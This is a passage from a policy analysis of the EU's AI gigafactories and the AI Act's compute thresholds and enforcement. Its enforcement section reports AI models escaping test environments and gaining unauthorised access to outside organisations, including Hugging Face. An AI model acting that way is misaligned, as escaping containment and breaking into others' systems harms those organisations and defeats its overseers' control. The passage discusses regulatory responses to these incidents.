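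The Commission presents the gigafactories as a way to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology, but their most important component, the chips, will come from the United States. *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* (2026) reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. It adds that consortia may still buy from any supplier in Europe or like-minded countries and may set aside part of their purchases for European start-ups.

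EuroHPC asks for more independence in software than in hardware. It expects each site to run on European-controlled software within four years of opening, but only encourages bidders to consider European chips by phase 2. Its scoring also rewards the latest processors. In November Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) described the demand for more powerful chips as pushing consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive models. A bidder that chose a slower European chip would take a considerable risk.

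The role of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, is more contentious. In March 2026 the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) urged EuroHPC to exclude any consortium dominated or controlled by non-European cloud providers. EuroHPC met part of this demand. European owners must control the company that coordinates each site, and the company that hosts it must have its seat in the EU. Staff must run the core systems from within the EU, under EU law.

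But EuroHPC lets hyperscalers rent capacity as anchor customers, meaning large customers whose long contracts make a site viable. They may use that capacity to run their own services, which need not meet the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the site. A European consortium could therefore own a gigafactory while an American company sold much of its output. Open Future, a digital policy think tank, points out that the companies with enough demand to support such large sites include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce.

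EuroHPC responds that hyperscalers would help the sites survive their first years. Bidders must present a timetable for widening their customer base, and sites must screen all users, including those who come through a hyperscaler. A public governance body must approve any agreement with a non-EU customer that raises concerns about the EU's security or strategic interests. These safeguards address who may use the machines but do much less about the commercial dependence that worries the critics, because a site that gets most of its income from one American customer cannot easily refuse that customer's terms.

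### Is there enough demand?

Deutsche Telekom, the most prominent potential bidder in Germany, doubts that the tender makes business sense. In November, Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*, in the trade magazine Computerworld, quoted the company's chief executive, Tim Höttges, as "somewhat disappointed". He had expected public bodies to use 30 to 35 per cent of a site's capacity, but now calculated that they would use no more than 10 to 15 per cent. He said his investors could not finance a gigafactory on those terms, and the company had not decided whether to build one.

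His original figure is close to the 34 per cent of equipment costs that the EU and the states could cover if each contributed 17 per cent. But the price of computing time must also cover buildings, electricity and staff, so the same money buys a smaller share of a site's capacity. This explains why the guaranteed use is lower than he had hoped, though it may not explain the size of the gap.

Höttges also complained that operators would have to keep 60 per cent of their capacity free for public bodies. EuroHPC's description of the purchase contains no such quota. Its 60 per cent figure for large sites applies to how public buyers divide their own time between types of service.

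The best evidence of demand is Telekom's own smaller AI centre in Munich, which opened in February 2026. Telekom sold all of the centre's capacity within months to customers such as Siemens and Daimler Truck, and is now doubling the number of chips. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, Bavaria's premier Markus Söder praised the project for needing no state money. The enlarged centre will draw 20 megawatts, about as much as EuroHPC expects of a medium gigafactory in phase 1. Telekom has shown that a company with good industrial contacts can fill a site of that size without subsidy, but it has not shown this for phase 2, when a site would need capacity for at least 120 or 150 megawatts.

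EuroHPC asks bidders to prove demand with letters of intent and signed contracts. Open Future raises a more basic objection, that the EU is betting on a kind of AI that needs such large sites. Companies will also be able to use the sites to adapt and run existing models rather than train very large ones, which makes the bet somewhat safer. But if European companies mostly need small models, more centres like the one in Munich would probably be enough.

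### The "CERN for AI" that researchers proposed

The Commission compared the gigafactories to CERN, borrowing an idea that some researchers had proposed for a different kind of institution. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, had called for a CERN for AI, a public research organisation meant to make advanced AI trustworthy. Scientists there would have worked on safety with computing power that otherwise only the largest companies can afford.

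EuroHPC calls a gigafactory a "facility of secure and trustworthy AI", by which it mostly means that EU law should govern the site and foreign governments should not be able to access its data. Operators must comply with the AI Act and offer tools for auditing models and limiting harmful output. To protect the EU's strategic interests, the public governance body will monitor who uses a site, but EuroHPC does not ask it to assess how dangerous a customer's model might be.

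The case for the industrial model is mainly financial. EuroHPC argues that sites costing €4 to 5 billion each need commercial income to last, and governments would have to pay nearly the whole cost of a public laboratory of the same size. Governments could still give some of their purchased time to safety researchers. For very large training runs, however, an operator only has to make its best efforts to free enough of the machine at once. Safety researchers at a gigafactory would have to work around paying customers, unlike scientists at CERN, whose experiments are the reason the machines run.

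## What gigafactory-scale computing means for general-purpose AI duties

A company that trains a very large model at a gigafactory will have duties under the AI Act if it places the model on the EU market. These duties, which have applied since August 2025, depend mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

### The two compute thresholds

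The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform. Because that is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a compute threshold. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This is roughly the compute used to train a model with one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same figure. Some models above the threshold are not general-purpose, such as one that only transcribes speech, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

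The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, in Article 51. A model above it is presumed to match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which makes it a systemic-risk model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, part of its online edition of the amended Act, shows that the Digital Omnibus on AI left this provision unchanged in July 2026.

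For many language models, training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore cross 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build it into their products, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless it is a systemic-risk model. Providers based outside the EU must usually appoint a representative inside it.

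*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers of systemic-risk models to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The second trigger matters for very large machines because a developer using 100,000 chips could otherwise reach nearly six times the threshold before notice was due. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate their training compute before the main run begins. A provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it cannot rely on its safety measures to show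 this. Its duties continue while the Commission decides.

Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that turns the Act's broad duties into specific measures. Signatories to its safety chapter send the AI Office a framework for managing severe risks and a report on each model. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code and may count this in their favour when setting a fine, though signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Companies that do not sign must explain how else they comply and can expect more requests for information.

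### How quickly a gigafactory would cross them

The Commission estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed a chip achieves in practice. Its guidelines list the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 as 989 trillion operations a second, or about 10¹⁵. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of these chips would perform 4×10¹⁹ operations a second. The table applies the same calculation to the minimum sizes in the gigafactory tender.

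| Site size in H100-equivalents | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Total after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (medium site, phase 1) | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days | 7.8×10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40,000 (large site, phase 1) | 1.7 hours | 7.2 days | 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP |
| 75,000 (medium site, phase 2) | 56 minutes | 3.9 days | 2.3×10²⁶ FLOP |
| 100,000 (large site, phase 2) | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 3.1×10²⁶ FLOP |

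These times assume that one customer uses the whole site without interruption, which will be rare at a site with many customers. They also assume a utilisation rate, and using the 50 per cent in the Commission's examples would shorten every time in the table by a fifth. A site with 100,000 of the newest chips would be several times faster, but one that only just met the tender's minimum would not be, because EuroHPC measures that minimum in H100-equivalents. Developers can also speed up training by calculating with less precise numbers. They would then cross the thresholds sooner, because the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision.

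Training a systemic-risk model doesn't require a gigafactory. On the same assumptions, about 3,200 H100s would reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in 90 days, and the German supercomputer JUPITER could reach it in 12 days. The gigafactories would mainly let more European developers cross the threshold, and do so more often.

Whether the sites count as "frontier", the industry's term for the most capable models, depends on the comparison. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier. A large gigafactory in phase 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month, enough to train a model on the scale of a leading one from 2026.

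However, a leading laboratory needs much more compute than one training run uses, because it also has to run experiments and serve its users. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that the computing equipment in Colossus 2, the largest site then operating, could draw 946 megawatts. A gigafactory needs capacity for at least 120 or 150 megawatts in phase 2, so all seven together would only roughly match Colossus 2. By the time the gigafactories expand, the leading laboratories will probably have moved further ahead. Kaplan also attributed most recent gains in capability to better algorithms, which a European developer cannot get by renting chips.

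### Who has to comply

The duties fall on the provider that places the model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. A company that trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in France has to comply, while one that trains a model in Finland but keeps it off the EU market would presumably have no provider duties. Offering access through a website or an app counts as placing a model on the market, as does using it internally for work that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights in the EU.

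The operator of a gigafactory is not the provider of its customers' models. When a developer uploads a model to someone else's online repository, the Commission treats the developer as the provider, and the same reasoning should apply to rented computing time. But an operator would become a provider if it developed a general-purpose model and offered it under its own name, for example as one of the ready-made AI services that public bodies will buy. Operators will also have to help with security, since a customer training a systemic-risk model must protect physical infrastructure that belongs to the operator. The operator and customer would probably have to settle this in their contract.

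The tender's safety conditions do not include an assessment of how dangerous a customer's model might be, so the sites depend on the AI Act for that.

A start-up that trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would use 2.7×10²⁴ FLOP, or about 39 days on 2,000 H100-equivalents, which falls between the two thresholds. It would need documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, or only the last two if it released the model free under an open-source licence. If its next model had 200 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would use 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP and cross the upper threshold. The start-up would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross it, perhaps before training starts, and an open licence would no longer exempt it from any duty. The Commission has promised some patience with companies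 that had not released a systemic-risk model before August 2025.

A company that adapts somebody else's open model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute as a sign of such a change. If the original took 6×10²⁵ FLOP, the company could use up to 2×10²⁵ FLOP, or about 23 days of computing on a whole medium site in phase 1, before it became a provider. Beyond that, it would have all the duties for a systemic-risk model.

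A company can also cross the higher threshold by adapting a model that falls below it. If the company uses 4×10²⁴ FLOP to adapt a model that took 8×10²⁴ FLOP to train, it passes the one-third mark. The Commission also wants providers to count the compute used to train any existing parameters they build on, so the company would apparently have a systemic-risk model of 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP.

In 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications would pass the one-third computing threshold, but gigafactories could make such modifications more common. The threshold is a poor guide to danger, though, because a company can remove a model's safeguards with very little computing. If the AI Office found out about this, it could still treat it as a significant change in systemic risk.

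A university may have no duties at all, because the Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption depends on purpose and has no compute limit. A university could therefore train a model with 3×10²⁵ FLOP at a gigafactory without notifying the Commission, provided it studied the model only in its laboratory. Its position would be less certain if it published the model, because supplying a model free of charge can count as placing it on the market. This applies only in the course of a commercial activity, however, and courts might not regard academic publication as commercial. An EU document published by IPEX, an information exchange for Europe's parliaments, acknowledges that the research exemptions need guidance.

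### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not force providers to comply, and the AI Office relied on technical discussions with them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, require access to models for evaluation and order providers to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) put the maximum fine at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, evaluators can also request source code.

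The AI Office still prefers discussion, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It also has few staff for anything else. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports them and can alert the Office to risky models. The Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies.

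The Commission soon had a difficult case for its new powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing, and in September Google reported a similar incident with Gemini. By 1 September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after finding their voluntary answers insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security,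 outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of early December, it had not announced a fine or market restriction against either company over the incidents.

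The main legal obstacle is the research exemption, which some lawyers argue puts internal testing outside the Act's reach. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, described the Act as product legislation, built around placing things on the market. He saw no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The Commission replied that a provider's duties last from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement.

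The Commission has good textual arguments. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's development, and the duty to notify can begin before training does. These arguments are strongest for a model its provider has released or plans to release, because its development and later sale belong to one lifecycle. They are weaker for a model the company never meant to sell, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development before they reach the market. The exemption for testing does not extend to trials in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to deliberate trials, and a court might not count an accidental escape as one.

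This dispute also matters for the gigafactories because, if the lawyers are right, the AI Office might have no power to act under the rules for systemic-risk models if a model at a European site broke into other organisations' computers before its release. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, believes the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a company facing a market restriction could say it had shut the model down and switched to another. He suggested that regulators might require companies to limit a model's internet access until they fix safety problems.

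### The Commission as customer and supervisor

The Commission will pay for computing time at the gigafactories through the EU budget and EuroHPC, while its AI Office supervises the companies that train models there. Virkkunen is responsible for both policies.

The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because the Commission will buy from gigafactory operators but supervise providers of general-purpose AI models. It will also have no share in the gigafactories' profits, because it will buy computing time instead of investing in the sites.

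The Commission has a political interest in the gigafactories' success. If the provider of a systemic-risk model rented a third of a site and the AI Office considered taking that model off the market, the provider might cancel its contract and leave the Commission's flagship project short of income. Nothing suggests that the Commission would treat such a customer leniently, but it would be tempted to, and more so if a gigafactory operator sold its own model to public bodies. The scientific panel offers some protection because its members are independent, though only the Commission can impose a fine. Favouritism would be easier to detect if the Commission published its reasons whenever it declined to act on one of the panel's alerts.

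### Raising, keeping or replacing the threshold

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the classification. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months and that the Commission had not committed to a change. Gigafactories strengthen the case for a higher threshold. If a medium site can cross the current one in 12 days, the category may fill with models well behind the best, and a small AI Office would have to spread its attention over all of them.

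The case for keeping the threshold depends on whether it is meant to catch dangerous models or the most advanced ones. The Act compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time, which implies that the threshold should rise as they improve. But a model does not become less useful to someone planning a cyberattack because a better one exists. Better algorithms also let developers get more capability from the same compute, so a model just above 10²⁵ FLOP may be more dangerous in 2026 than it would have been in 2023. By Kaplan's figures, raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would remove most of the Claude models released in 2026 from the presumption, including some that advanced the frontier. The Commission would then have to bring them in by evaluating their capabilities or designating them.

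Other critics doubt that compute is the right measure at all. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) identified three developments that undermine it: more efficient training, reinforcement learning (in which a model improves through trial and error), and distillation (in which a smaller model learns from a larger one). Distillation is a particular problem because the Commission's rules do not require a provider to count the compute that went into the larger model, so the smaller one can inherit much of its ability while staying below the threshold. LexisNexis discussed using qualitative criteria instead, as well as rules that apply to the developer rather than to each model.

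A provider can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, and regulators can check the figure against the number of chips it rented. Capability tests would measure danger better, but they can only be run once the model exists. Compute is therefore more useful as an early warning than as a final judgement. The Commission could keep 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for notification and use capability tests to decide which of those providers should have the full duties. Article 51 already allows it to add benchmarks alongside the threshold without new legislation.
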